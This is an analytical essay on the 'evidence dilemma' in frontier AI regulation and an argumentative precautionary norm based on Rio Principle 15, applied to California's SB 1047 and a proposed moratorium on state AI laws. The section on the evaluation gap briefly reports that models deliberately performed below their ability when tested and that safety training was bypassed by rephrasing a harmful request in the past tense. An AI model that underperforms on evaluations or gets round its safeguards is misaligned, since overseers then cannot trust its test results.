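# The Evidence Dilemma in Frontier AI Policy and the Argumentative Precautionary Principle

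## What is the evidence dilemma in frontier AI policy?

The evidence dilemma in frontier AI policy is the choice between acting on AI risks before the evidence is clear and waiting for clearer evidence, when action may then come too late. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write prose, program, analyse data and do many other tasks, whereas older AI systems did one. A handful of companies build them, and governments have to decide what rules, if any, those companies should follow. For some of the gravest harms under discussion, such as AI help with biological weapons or AI systems escaping human control, researchers rely mostly on laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

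The term "evidence dilemma" comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments agreed to support such an assessment in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. An interim version followed in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated an advisory panel. The British government helped to run the secretariat, but the experts had full discretion over the content. They deliberately described the dilemma without recommending policies, and wrote that policymakers must themselves choose "the appropriate level of prudence and caution" where a risk remains ambiguous. The experts could hardly have agreed on how cautious to be, since experts who read the same evidence put large-scale harm anywhere from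 a few years to decades away.

### How the wording changed

The January 2025 edition describes a dilemma for governments, which can act early on limited evidence or wait for stronger evidence. Early measures might turn out to be "ineffective or unnecessary", either because they fail to reduce the risk or because the risk never arrives. Waiting "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible", for instance if capabilities suddenly improve and create new risks. According to the executive summary, the faster a risk emerges, the less a government can do by reacting to it and the more useful preparation is. Yet while the evidence is incomplete, nobody can be sure whether the risk will emerge at all, or whether it already has. Bengio and his group offer a modest example, student cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

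In that version of the dilemma, acting early risks only wasted effort, while waiting risks a loss that no later measure could repair. A reader might well take the passage as an implicit argument for early action.

The second edition is harder to read that way. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published it in February, with guidance from over 100 experts and again without policy recommendations. They narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because they think the dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest. In the introduction, and in nearly the same words in the risk management chapter, they warn that policymakers who act too early risk "ineffective or even harmful interventions". In the executive summary they write that early action can entrench ineffective interventions. The word "unnecessary" no longer appears in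 any of these passages. A government could have done without an unnecessary rule, but a harmful rule leaves people worse off than no rule, so the doubt now concerns the remedy as well as the threat. The warning about waiting is also weaker, because waiting can now leave society "vulnerable", whereas in the 2025 edition it could make mitigation impossible.

The newest version comes from the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by a 40-member body that the General Assembly set up in 2025. The panel, which calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", wrote in July 2026 that policymakers need evidence for consequential decisions, but that evidence trails the development of AI and may arrive after the time for deciding has passed. Citing the 2026 safety report, the panel's governance chapter restates the choice as one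 between deciding now "with insufficient scientific grounding" and waiting until it may be too late to intervene. Neither passage mentions the possible downsides of acting early. Elsewhere, however, the panel counts over 40 types of governance instrument and finds that these rarely come with any measurement of real-world effectiveness.

Bengio chaired both editions of the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, so three statements in eighteen months are weaker confirmation than they seem. Still, the framing has spread. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes the January 2025 passage in full and adds that carefully tailored policy can speed up the growth of scientific understanding. If that is right, governments can obtain some of the evidence through policy.

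The UN panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who is not bound by that mandate, told governments at the launch "do not wait", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026). The advice may be right, but it follows from the dilemma only with a further premise about whether acting too early or waiting too long is worse.

### Why the evidence comes late

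Part of the delay comes from how developers make these models. Engineers design an aeroplane part by part and can explain what each part does. Developers instead train a frontier model with an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's output matches the training data. They do not program its abilities by hand, and they cannot always predict which ones will emerge in the next model. The training objective also differs somewhat from what developers want. It may reward a model for predicting the next word, while they hope for accurate and helpful answers. Manufacturers in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet provide robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

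The speed of development makes this worse because capabilities improve from month to month, while a major law takes years to draft, negotiate and put into force. A rule can be outdated by the time it takes effect. Some existing schemes apply extra duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers later found that they could also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each problem, which a training threshold does not count.

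Developers test models heavily before release, but test scores are a poor guide to behaviour in the world, which limits how far testing can make up for the lack of prediction. Bengio and colleagues call this shortfall the "evaluation gap". They cite a study in which researchers gave language models extra training to make them sound warm. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts. Another team looked at more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting and found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong benchmark results.

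Some of the mismatch comes from the tests. A model can reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, and it may have memorised published solutions during training. Some comes from the models, which increasingly distinguish tests from real use and, in experiments, have performed below their ability when evaluated. Testers also cannot try everything. For example, researchers have got past a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

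A developer can therefore finish testing without knowing whether a model is safe or dangerous. In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had no proof that the models would do so, and a regulator with the same results would have faced the same uncertainty.

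Developers already hold other evidence privately. They know what data went into a model, what safety problems turned up during development and how the model did on internal tests. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public. They keep much of this information to themselves, partly for legitimate reasons such as intellectual property and security. Outsiders cannot easily reconstruct it, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The United Nations panel notes that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Medicines and aircraft, by contrast, go through standardised independent assessment.

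Waiting alone will not remove this last cause of delay, because it gives a government no right to see a company's files. A government that waits may still benefit from better testing methods and a better theory of how models work.

### The case of o3

All these difficulties arose together in the few weeks around the first edition. The experts stopped writing on 5 December 2024. Before the edition appeared in January, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a chair's note at the front. The model had done significantly better than any predecessor on a number of the field's hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. On some of these tests, it outperformed many, but not all, human experts. On one test of abstract reasoning, it reached a level that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. He took the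 results as a sign that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, in particular through inference scaling, which gives a model more computing power for each problem.

Bengio could tell policymakers very little about the danger posed by o3. OpenAI had not released the model, and there was no public information about how it would perform on open-ended work outside the tests. Earlier AI advances in science and programming had produced new evidence of cyber and biological risks, so o3's test results plausibly mattered for both, though the same abilities might also help defenders. For the moment, there was no information to confirm or rule out "major novel and/or immediate risks". Bengio asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts assessed its risks. Their synthesis had taken about a year, and it was out of date before publication on a point that affected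 most of its subject.

The note is good evidence that AI capabilities can advance faster than our ability to assess them, but it is not evidence that o3 was dangerous. People who favor waiting could cite it as easily as people who favor acting.

AI has continued to progress quickly. According to the United Nations panel, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Knowledge of harm has grown less evenly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were using general-purpose AI in cyber operations. Five months later, the UN panel reported that scientists still poorly understood the extent of the risk from AI-assisted biological weapons. The dilemma is therefore sharper for some risks than for others, and the right time to regulate may differ between them.

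### Three choices and a principle

Most proposals for frontier AI recommend licensing, monitoring or waiting. Licensing requires developers to get official permission before training or releasing a frontier model. Monitoring requires them to test, report, disclose or admit auditors, but lets them release models without permission. Waiting means adopting no new binding duties for now, with or without a stated condition for acting later.

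Licensing gives a regulator the power to block a model's release, which monitoring does not. A rule that a company must test its model and send the results to an agency a month before release is monitoring, however burdensome the tests. It becomes licensing if the company must also wait for the agency's approval. China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to introduce measures that should produce more evidence, including safety evaluations, public disclosures and incident reports. As Bengio and colleagues describe them, these are mostly monitoring.

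A government can take the risks seriously and still be waiting. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Several include if-then commitments, in which the company promises to apply certain safeguards if a model shows a certain dangerous capability. A government is waiting if it relies on such promises and imposes no requirements of its own, or if it announces that it will legislate once a stated sign of danger appears.

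The 2025 edition said that early warning systems and risk management frameworks might reduce the dilemma. Some trigger specific measures when new evidence of risk appears, while others require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. A government that uses the first kind may still be waiting for evidence before it acts. If officials can reject a developer's evidence and stop the release, the second kind is a form of licensing.

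Lawyers and philosophers have long debated the precautionary principle as a guide to decisions under this kind of uncertainty. The principle developed in environmental policy, where its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. Its core idea is that a serious threat can warrant a response before scientists have proved it. Some versions are prescriptive. When a threat meets stated conditions, they require the regulator to act, for example by banning the activity or making its promoter first show that it is safe. A prescriptive version could require a government to license frontier models. Other versions are argumentative. They prescribe no action and govern only which arguments count, ruling out lack of scientific certainty about a serious threat as a reason to postpone protection. A minister who accepts an argumentative version may still decide against licensing, but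 needs a better reason than that the harm is not yet proved.

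## What does an argumentative precautionary norm forbid?

The argumentative reading of the precautionary principle rests on one sentence of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments agreed on at a conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. In Principle 15, they first asked states to apply "the precautionary approach" widely, according to their capabilities, to protect the environment. They then explained the approach in the key sentence, which has four parts: a threat, a lack of certainty, a reason states may not use, and a class of protective measures.

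### Principle 15, clause by clause

The sentence applies only where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". Either adjective is enough, so a serious harm that people could later repair still qualifies. The threat does need some support. When the Australian telephone company Telstra wanted to put two antennas on the roof of a club in a Sydney suburb, residents feared the radiation and the local council refused permission. On appeal, the objectors asked the court to apply the precautionary principle. *Getting connected with the precautionary principle* (Bateman and Cashmere, 2006) recounts how Justice Preston treated the threat and the uncertainty as separate conditions, and found no threat. Experts had testified that the emissions "would not conceivably cause any adverse biological health effect", and the residents' fear was not a substitute for evidence. Preston did not require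 observed damage, however, and scientifically reasonable scenarios or models of possible harm could help to establish a threat. This matters for AI, where much of the evidence about the gravest harms comes from such scenarios and models.

Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) point out in *Five charges against the precautionary principle* that the next element, the "lack of full scientific certainty", is a precondition for precaution. Once the evidence is conclusive, people who still demand protection are asking for prevention.

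Under the third clause, a government may not use the missing certainty as a reason for "postponing" protection. Judges have disagreed about how literally to take that word. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Friends of the Gelorup Corridor Inc v Minister for the Environment* (2023), a community group challenged the approval of a ring road in Western Australia that would clear around 80 hectares of habitat of the critically endangered western ringtail possum. Australian law repeats the Rio sentence almost word for word, but omits "cost-effective". According to Maddocks' *A cautious approach to the precautionary principle* (2023), a law firm's summary of the ruling, Justices Jackson and Kennett reasoned that an official who approves or refuses a road does not postpone a protective measure. The principle therefore did not apply directly to the decision, although the official still had to keep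 it in mind. Justice Feutrill also ruled against the group, but he thought that refusing a project could itself be a protective measure and saw "no real difficulty" in applying the principle.

A similar dispute could easily arise over AI. A minister who shelves a licensing bill is clearly postponing a measure, but an official deciding on a particular model under an existing licensing law is in the same position as the official who approved the road. On the literal reading, the norm applies directly to the minister and is only a value for the official to bear in mind.

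Finally, the measures must be "cost-effective". In ordinary economic usage, a measure is cost-effective if it provides a given amount of protection more cheaply than the alternatives do. A stricter reading, on which the expected benefits must exceed the costs, would greatly weaken the prohibition, because a government can't calculate expected benefits without knowing how likely the harm is. A minister who may not cite uncertainty as a reason to wait could then argue that, because of the uncertainty, nobody can show that the measure is cost-effective. The ordinary meaning avoids this problem and still lets a government turn down an expensive measure when a cheaper one would protect people equally well.

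### Two kinds of precautionary principle

The sentence does not oblige a state to take any particular measure, so Sandin, Peterson and their co-authors class it as argumentative. They contrast it with prescriptive versions, which they reduce to a four-part formula: if there is a threat, and the threat is uncertain, then some kind of action is mandatory. Before anyone can apply a prescriptive principle, they must settle which hazards it covers, how much evidence (short of certainty) is enough, which measures it recommends, and whether it requires those measures or merely permits them.

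A prescriptive rule for AI might require a developer to obtain a licence before releasing a frontier model if credible evidence suggests that the model could help novices make a biological weapon. That rule has an answer in each of the four places, so people would know what it required even if they objected to some of the answers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a well-known environmental example, a statement written by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at the 1998 Wingspread conference. They declared that when an activity raises threats of harm, "precautionary measures should be taken", even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects.

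The Rio sentence has the threat and the uncertainty that the formula requires, but its command restricts an argument. Sandin and colleagues describe it as "a restriction on dialogue", and set the argumentative kind aside as undemanding. They also object to calling the two kinds "weak" and "strong", as an earlier writer had, because the difference is "one of kind rather than degree". They are right, because a government could strengthen the Rio sentence by extending it to minor harms or by dropping "cost-effective", and the sentence would still not tell anyone to act.

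Some philosophers describe the argumentative idea more loosely. Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, takes it to mean only that people may sometimes act on thin evidence if the stakes look high. A government that accepted only this permission could still decline to act and give the lack of proof as its reason, whereas under Principle 15 it would need another reason for delay.

It is easy to slide from the argumentative version to the prescriptive one. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article on AI, begins its argument by claiming that a lack of scientific certainty about a threat is not a valid reason for failing to address it. It then states in the next sentence that the precautionary principle "requires states to act". The second claim does not follow from the first, since a state may have other reasons for holding back. A duty to act would have to come from the article's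 other premises, which may be sound: that waiting for conclusive evidence may mean acting too late, that the benefits of AI do not justify delay, and that the human right to life gives states positive duties.

### When absence of evidence counts

Sandin and colleagues think an argumentative version of the precautionary principle does little more than forbid arguments from ignorance. People argue from ignorance when they conclude that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. For example, someone might argue, "Nobody has shown that this model can help to build a weapon, so it can't." Some philosophers reject all such reasoning. One of them, Robinson, wrote in 1971 that ignorance is a good ground "for suspending judgement, but not for taking a side" (quoted in Cummings, 2020, *Arguing from Ignorance*).

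This is too sweeping, as an example from Cummings shows. A traveller reads the timetable for the train from Belfast to Dublin, finds no stop at Newry and concludes that the train does not stop there. The conclusion is reasonable because a timetable should list every stop and the traveller has read all of it. Walton (1995), in *Arguments from Ignorance*, gave the general defence of such inferences, which he thought reasonable in some settings and fallacious in others. They depend on the premise, usually unstated, that if the claim were true, we would know it. One of his examples is a thorough FBI investigation that finds nothing against a suspect. The investigators would probably have found evidence of guilt if it existed, so its absence counts in the suspect's favour.

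*On Arguments from Ignorance* (Hinton, 2018) states the missing premise more carefully, saying that we can reasonably expect reliable evidence to be available to us if the claim were true. Anyone who hears "there is no evidence of harm" can then ask whether reliable evidence really is lacking and whether we should have expected to have it by now, though most disputes are about the second question.

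When a company or a minister reports "no evidence" that a model is dangerous, this could mean that people looked for danger and found none, or that nobody has looked yet. The same ambiguity arose in April 2020, when the World Health Organization announced that there was no evidence that people who had recovered from COVID-19 were protected against a second infection. As *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* shows, a reader could take this to mean that scientists had looked for immunity and failed to find it, or that they had not looked yet. The first would be a reason to doubt immunity, while the second would reveal very little about it.

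Even a serious search can miss rare harms. Cummings describes a trial in which a company gives a new cholesterol drug to 10,000 people in five countries. Independent experts review the results, find no evidence of harm and conclude that the drug is harmless. The results are good evidence that the drug has no common side effects, but rather poor evidence about rare ones. If the drug injured one person in 1,000, the chance of seeing no injury among 10,000 people would be less than one in 20,000. If it injured one person in 10,000, that chance would be about 37%.

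AI tests differ in the same way. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a new model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon. The developer runs a short multiple-choice quiz that would detect a dangerous model only 10% of the time, and the model passes. Assume that a harmless model always passes. If p is the initial probability of danger and d is the chance that the test would detect it, the probability of danger after a pass is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). Here it falls from 20% to about 18%. The result is very weak evidence of safety, so a minister who cites it as a reason not to act is arguing from ignorance.

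Suppose instead that independent biologists spend months with the model. They remove its safeguards, train it further to bring out hidden abilities, and watch novices attempt realistic laboratory tasks with its help. If these tests would detect a dangerous model 95% of the time, a pass lowers the probability that the model is dangerous to about 1%. The minister can now argue that a thorough search found no danger, and the norm permits this argument because it is based on evidence. The figures in both cases are invented, and nobody can yet calculate d with much confidence for a real model. Because of the evaluation gap, an honest estimate of d will often be lower than the effort spent on testing suggests. A pass is also evidence only about the danger that the testers looked for, and it is weak evidence about the company's next model.

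Principle 15 forbids more than this fallacy. Suppose a minister accepts that a danger may well be real but refuses to impose duties on an industry until scientists have proved it. The minister has chosen a standard of proof for government action without concluding anything from ignorance about whether the danger exists. That is not an error of logic, but Principle 15 still rules it out. *Taking action on developmental toxicity*, a paper about chemicals that harm children's development, groups both mistakes under the name "uncertainty objection". Some people assume that a substance is harmless because nobody has proved it harmful, while others hold that the best rule is to treat a known toxin as innocent until proved guilty. Logic is enough to refute the first view, but the second is a policy, so anyone who rejects it needs an argument about the consequences of being wrong.

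Principle 15 also does not prescribe the opposite policy. Walton thought it prudent to assume that a gun is loaded if you do not know that it is unloaded. Hinton replies that we actually infer only that it might be loaded, and act accordingly, which he calls "merely a principle of precaution". That principle is prescriptive because it is a rule about how to handle the gun. The argumentative norm alone would forbid someone from using "nobody has proved that it is loaded" as a reason to put off checking the chamber, but it would not require them to check.

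### A version for AI, in three strengths

Principle 15 concerns the environment, so a norm for AI has to be an adaptation. It could read:

*Where frontier AI poses a credible threat of serious or irreversible harm, lack of full scientific certainty about that threat shall not count as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against it.*

"Harm" replaces environmental damage, so that the norm covers deaths, attacks on infrastructure and the loss of human control over AI systems. "Credible" makes explicit Justice Preston's requirement in the Telstra case that the threat have some scientific support. The words "about that threat" make the norm narrower than the original, because the drafters at Rio did not specify what the certainty had to be about.

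The word "full" is still difficult. People who invoke the Rio Declaration often mean something more demanding than its wording supports. A norm of this type can have at least three levels of strength.

| What the norm bars | What a minister may no longer say | What a minister may still say |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding full certainty | "We will act once scientists are certain." | "We will act once the evidence is strong." |
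| Demanding strong evidence | "We will act once the evidence is strong." | "Some evidence would be enough, but here there is hardly any." |
| Any appeal to weak evidence | "There is hardly any evidence for this threat." | "The measure would cost too much." |

A norm against demanding full certainty forbids little, though how little depends on what "full certainty" means. Cummings quotes the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who distinguishes certainty beyond any reasonable doubt from certainty beyond any possible doubt. No empirical science provides the second kind, and few ministers would admit to waiting for it, so forbidding that demand would change little. If "full" means beyond reasonable doubt, the norm has some effect, because politicians do cite a lack of proof as reason enough not to act. But a minister could still comply and delay a bill by saying "the evidence is not yet strong enough"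 instead of "the harm is not yet proved".

To stop this manoeuvre, a government might also bar demands for strong evidence. It would then need to say how much evidence a minister may reasonably ask for, and the norm contains no such standard. *Taking action on developmental toxicity* proposes replacing proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" with a "preponderance of evidence", meaning that a claim is more likely true than false. Sandin and colleagues offer phrases such as "scientifically supported strong suspicions", and mention a Swedish chemicals law of 1985 that required a "reasonable scientific foundation". They report that most formulations of the precautionary principle specify no level of evidence, and regard this as a gap that its supporters must fill.

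A preponderance test, which requires a claim to be more likely than not, would work badly for AI unless the government also said which claim it applied to. The claim that a given model will cause a catastrophe may never pass, even if the chance is one in twenty and far too high to ignore. But the claim that the model gives novices substantial help with dangerous biology might pass after a few good experiments. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 could not rule out that their models would give such help. That might have been enough for a government to act under a "reasonable suspicion" standard, but it was not enough under a preponderance standard, because failing to rule something out does not make it likely. A government has to choose between these standards on other grounds, such as the size of the harm and the cost of the measure.

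Barring any appeal to weak evidence would remove the need for a standard, but it would unacceptably forbid a sensible reason for postponing work on some threats. A regulator might have enough staff to work on only one catastrophic threat. One candidate is AI help with biological weapons, for which there are laboratory studies and test results. The other is a scenario that somebody invented last week and posted online. Both would be terrible if they happened. The sensible reason to start with biological weapons is that the evidence for the other threat is weak, but the regulator could not give that reason under such a bar.

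Critics have long made a similar complaint against precaution in general. Sandin and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary food colouring, R&D Orange No. 17, that carries a cancer risk of one in 10^19 over a seventy-year life. If all eight billion people alive ate it for life, the chance of a single resulting cancer would be less than one in a billion, yet an absolutist version of the principle would ban it. Sandin and colleagues reply that no authoritative version requires precaution without specific evidence of a possible hazard, and that supporters can also adopt a *de minimis* rule, under which regulators ignore risks below some very low threshold. Regulators can apply this rule without knowing the exact probability, as long as they can judge whether it falls below the threshold.

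Neither reply successfully defends a bar on every appeal to weak evidence. A regulator has a figure for the risk from the food colouring, but nobody has one for a novel AI threat, so an official who thinks that risk negligible will usually have to argue that the evidence for it is poor. The same argument decided the Telstra case. If officials may use it to show that a threat is not credible, the norm does not bar every appeal to weak evidence. If they may not, any fear can trigger the norm.

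The AI wording above keeps the word "full", so it has only the weakest of the three strengths. It forbids the objection that the harm is not yet proved. A government that wants it to forbid more must add and defend a standard of evidence.

### A filter on reasons

An argumentative precautionary norm bars one of the reasons that people offer for postponing protection. The government can still choose any of its options, which here are licensing, monitoring and waiting.

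A minister might give three reasons for delaying a licensing bill: nobody has proved that frontier models are dangerous, the new agency could not hire enough qualified staff for two years, and a duty to report test results would give most of the same protection for less money. The norm forbids only the first reason. Colleagues can still debate whether the other two are true and whether they justify the delay, so both licensing and waiting remain possible.

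A precautionary rule can also filter options. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one, formulated by Martin Peterson in 2003, that rules out any act with a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than some fixed level. Like the argumentative norm, Peterson's rule does not choose among the remaining acts, but it could rule out waiting. The argumentative norm cannot, however bad the possible outcome, because it does not apply to acts themselves. Even Daniel Steel's "Meta Precautionary Principle", which has much the same content as the Rio sentence, needs further rules before it recommends a precaution.

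The norm also does not add weight to one side. Justice Preston held that once there is a serious threat and scientific uncertainty about it, the decision-maker must assume that the threat is real, which shifts the burden of proof to the project's proponent. The decision-maker then considers the assumed damage along with everything else. Justice Feutrill took a similar view in the ring road case. On their approach, an uncertain harm is weighed as if it were certain. Maddocks reports that Justices Jackson and Kennett saw the principle as a rule about how to act on evidence, with no weight of its own, which is closer to the filter account. Under a filter, an uncertain harm gets only the weight the evidence supports, so a small chance of disaster still counts as a small chance.

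The norm restricts only reasons for postponing protection, not reasons for hurrying it. An activist who says "nobody has proved this model safe, so it must be dangerous, and we should ban it today" is arguing from ignorance, just as the minister who relied on the multiple-choice quiz was. Robinson would have objected to both arguments, but Principle 15 forbids only the minister's, because the activist is not asking anyone to wait.

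## What would the norm require of AI regulators?

To show compliance with the argumentative norm, an official who postponed a frontier AI law would have to state the reason, show that it goes beyond a lack of proof of harm, and give the estimate of risk, cost or effectiveness it is based on.

Principle 15 does not mention any of these duties. They follow from what outsiders would need to check whether a government had obeyed it. If a minister shelves a bill without explanation, nobody can tell whether lack of proof was the reason. The duty to give an estimate goes furthest beyond the text, and a government could refuse to give one and still comply with the norm as written. But without an estimate, outsiders cannot tell whether an official who says "the bill would cost too much" is really rejecting it because the danger is unproved.

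The estimate can be rough. Suppose a testing duty would cost the industry $100 million a year and prevent one in ten of the catastrophes it is aimed at, each of which would do $100 billion of damage. The duty is worth its cost if the yearly chance of such a catastrophe is above 1%, because 1% of a tenth of $100 billion is $100 million. If C is the yearly cost, L the damage and e the share of catastrophes prevented, the break-even probability is C/(eL). A minister who rejects this duty as too expensive is in effect assuming that the chance is below 1%. Colleagues can then ask why the minister thinks it is so low, and "nobody has proved otherwise" is not an acceptable answer. The figures are invented, and many people would dispute putting a price on deaths or judging a gamble by its average result, but the calculation shows what someone who objects to the cost must believe about the danger.

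Officials usually give several reasons for a decision, and the norm may bar one that made no difference to it. A reason is pivotal if the decision would have been different without it. Outsiders cannot know an official's motives, but they can delete the barred reason from the published text and check whether the remaining reasons still support the conclusion. Because this tests only the argument, an official who acted on the barred reason alone can still pass by adding better ones.

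### Who would have to comply

The norm would bind whoever decides whether to postpone protection in a state that adopted it. That includes legislators voting on a bill, a governor or minister who can veto a law or move its start date, and an agency with the power to write rules. Agencies are the easiest to hold to the norm, since they often have to publish their reasons and courts can often review them. Legislatures are the hardest, because members may vote against a bill for many different reasons, none of which belongs to the chamber as a whole. In practice, the duties would fall on the people who speak for a decision, such as a committee chair or the responsible minister.

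Many arguments about AI rules come from think tanks, companies, politicians in another chamber and others who don't make the decisions. The norm does not bind them in the same way as decision-makers. But their arguments are also worth sorting, because Sandin and colleagues called the norm a restriction on dialogue, and a governor who adopts a lobbyist's argument adopts its faults.

### When a threat is credible enough

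The norm applies only to credible threats, and Justice Preston was willing to count scientifically reasonable scenarios and models as evidence that a threat is credible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly accepts prediction, simulation, historical comparison and adversarial testing (in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave) as evidence, alongside observed harm. It notes that medicine can often require randomised trials, but that the science of AI evaluation is too immature for a comparable standard. It does not specify how much of this broader evidence is enough.

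A workable threshold would require that somebody can describe the steps from the model to the harm, and that there is some positive evidence for the doubtful steps. It isn't enough that nobody has ruled a step out. AI-assisted cyberattacks pass easily. According to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute found that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. The test did no damage, but it is direct evidence on the doubtful step, whether a model can do the hacking. A scenario that somebody posted online without such evidence fails. Loss of human control falls in between, because experiments support some steps while others rest mostly on theory, and reasonable people will disagree about whether it passes.

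The threshold for a credible threat can be low, because a government that wrongly treats a threat as credible loses only one excuse for delay and still has every option. A prescriptive principle would need a higher threshold, because a mistake under it could lead to a ban.

Fairness also requires judging an argument by the evidence available when it was made. The 2026 hacking result does not show that someone who doubted such dangers in 2024 argued badly.

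### Two arguments against California's SB 1047

The best-known American dispute over frontier AI was about California's Senate Bill 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024. According to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024), the bill aimed to prevent the use of models above a certain computing power for "critical harms", such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction. It would have required developers to adopt safeguards, exposed them to a form of liability and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

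Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, but he rejected the reason that the norm bars. He agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve (Newsom, 2024). His main objection was to the bill's scope. He said it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", so it could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards even to basic functions. The norm allows these objections because they concern a particular measure.

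Newsom also wrote that a California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but how to classify this statement is disputable. He may have wanted evidence about which models are dangerous, so that the legislature could regulate the right ones. His request for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems fits that reading. Or he may have wanted evidence that the catastrophe was a real prospect, which fits his praise for federal guidance against "demonstrable risks". On the second reading, he was asking for something close to proof, but not for full certainty. The statement would therefore not violate the norm as worded, though it would violate a stronger norm against demanding strong evidence. The message as a whole is best classed as mixed.

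Without the demand for evidence, Newsom's other reasons still support the veto, but less than he suggested. If small models may be as dangerous as large ones, the obvious remedy is to cover both, and the veto left both uncovered. To justify a veto rather than a request for a wider bill, he had to argue that the bill would create a false sense of security or hold back useful innovation, and he gave no estimate for either. His warning about small models also predicted a harm that nobody had yet observed, much like the warnings behind the bill. Still, he commissioned the California report that same month and signed a narrower law, SB 53, a year later, so the lack of proof was probably not his deciding reason.

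Representative Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, came closer to giving the reason the norm bars. On 7 August 2024 she wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, urging the legislature to "put this bill aside for further study and consideration" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said there was "little scientific evidence of harm" in the form of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, whereas discrimination and misinformation were already doing damage.

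Lofgren's defenders could say that she was denying the threat was credible, which the norm permits, but her own letter undermines this defence. She did cite a paper on the point, and "little evidence" is a stronger complaint than "no certainty". But she also wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy", and that the standard evaluations a developer would need to tell whether a system could cause critical harm did not yet exist. If she was right, there would have been little evidence of such harm in August 2024 whether or not the models were dangerous. Unlike the experts in the Telstra case, who had a finding to report, Lofgren mostly reported a lack of findings in a field that, by her own account, could not yet produce them.

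Most of her letter was about the bill itself. She objected that it would make companies follow guidance that the federal standards institute had not yet written. It would also hold developers liable when others misused their models, so companies might stop releasing the open models that smaller firms rely on. The bill required a kill switch, and she doubted that any entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time. She cited Meta's recent decision to keep some models out of Europe as a sign that companies do walk away from strict rules. She also cited a federal report on open models, written after a public consultation, which recommended monitoring risks without restricting access for the time being. The norm allows all of these arguments, including the appeal to the federal report, because the report was based on an inquiry into the question.

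The reasons Lofgren gives that the norm allows support removing or delaying the provisions on liability, guidance and kill switches, but not shelving the whole bill. She herself liked its protections for whistleblowers and its plan for public research computing. "Further study" is ambiguous in the same way as Newsom's demand for evidence. The norm allows delay to study how to write good standards, but delay to study whether the catastrophe is real comes close to the reason it bars.

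*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists Newsom and Lofgren together among people who call for "evidence-based" AI policy. The two used similar words, but the argument in Lofgren's letter depends much more on the demand for evidence than Newsom's does.

### The proposal to suspend state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans proposed barring states for ten years from enforcing laws on AI models and systems. The text, which Zweifel-Keegan quotes in *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, covered both existing and new laws. That month, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in detail to a House subcommittee for what he called a "learning period moratorium".

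Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills introduced in less than five months. He said an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage would face hundreds of different definitions, compliance requirements and liability threats, and that the country would lose ground to China. He thought existing laws on unfair practices, civil rights and defective products could deal with AI harms. As a precedent, he cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, in which Congress stopped states from imposing certain taxes on online commerce. Senator Ted Cruz had cited the same law on 8 May at the Senate Commerce Committee hearing *Winning the AI Race* (2025). Cruz also said that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one was now more than 50% larger, which he attributed almost entirely to technology and shale.

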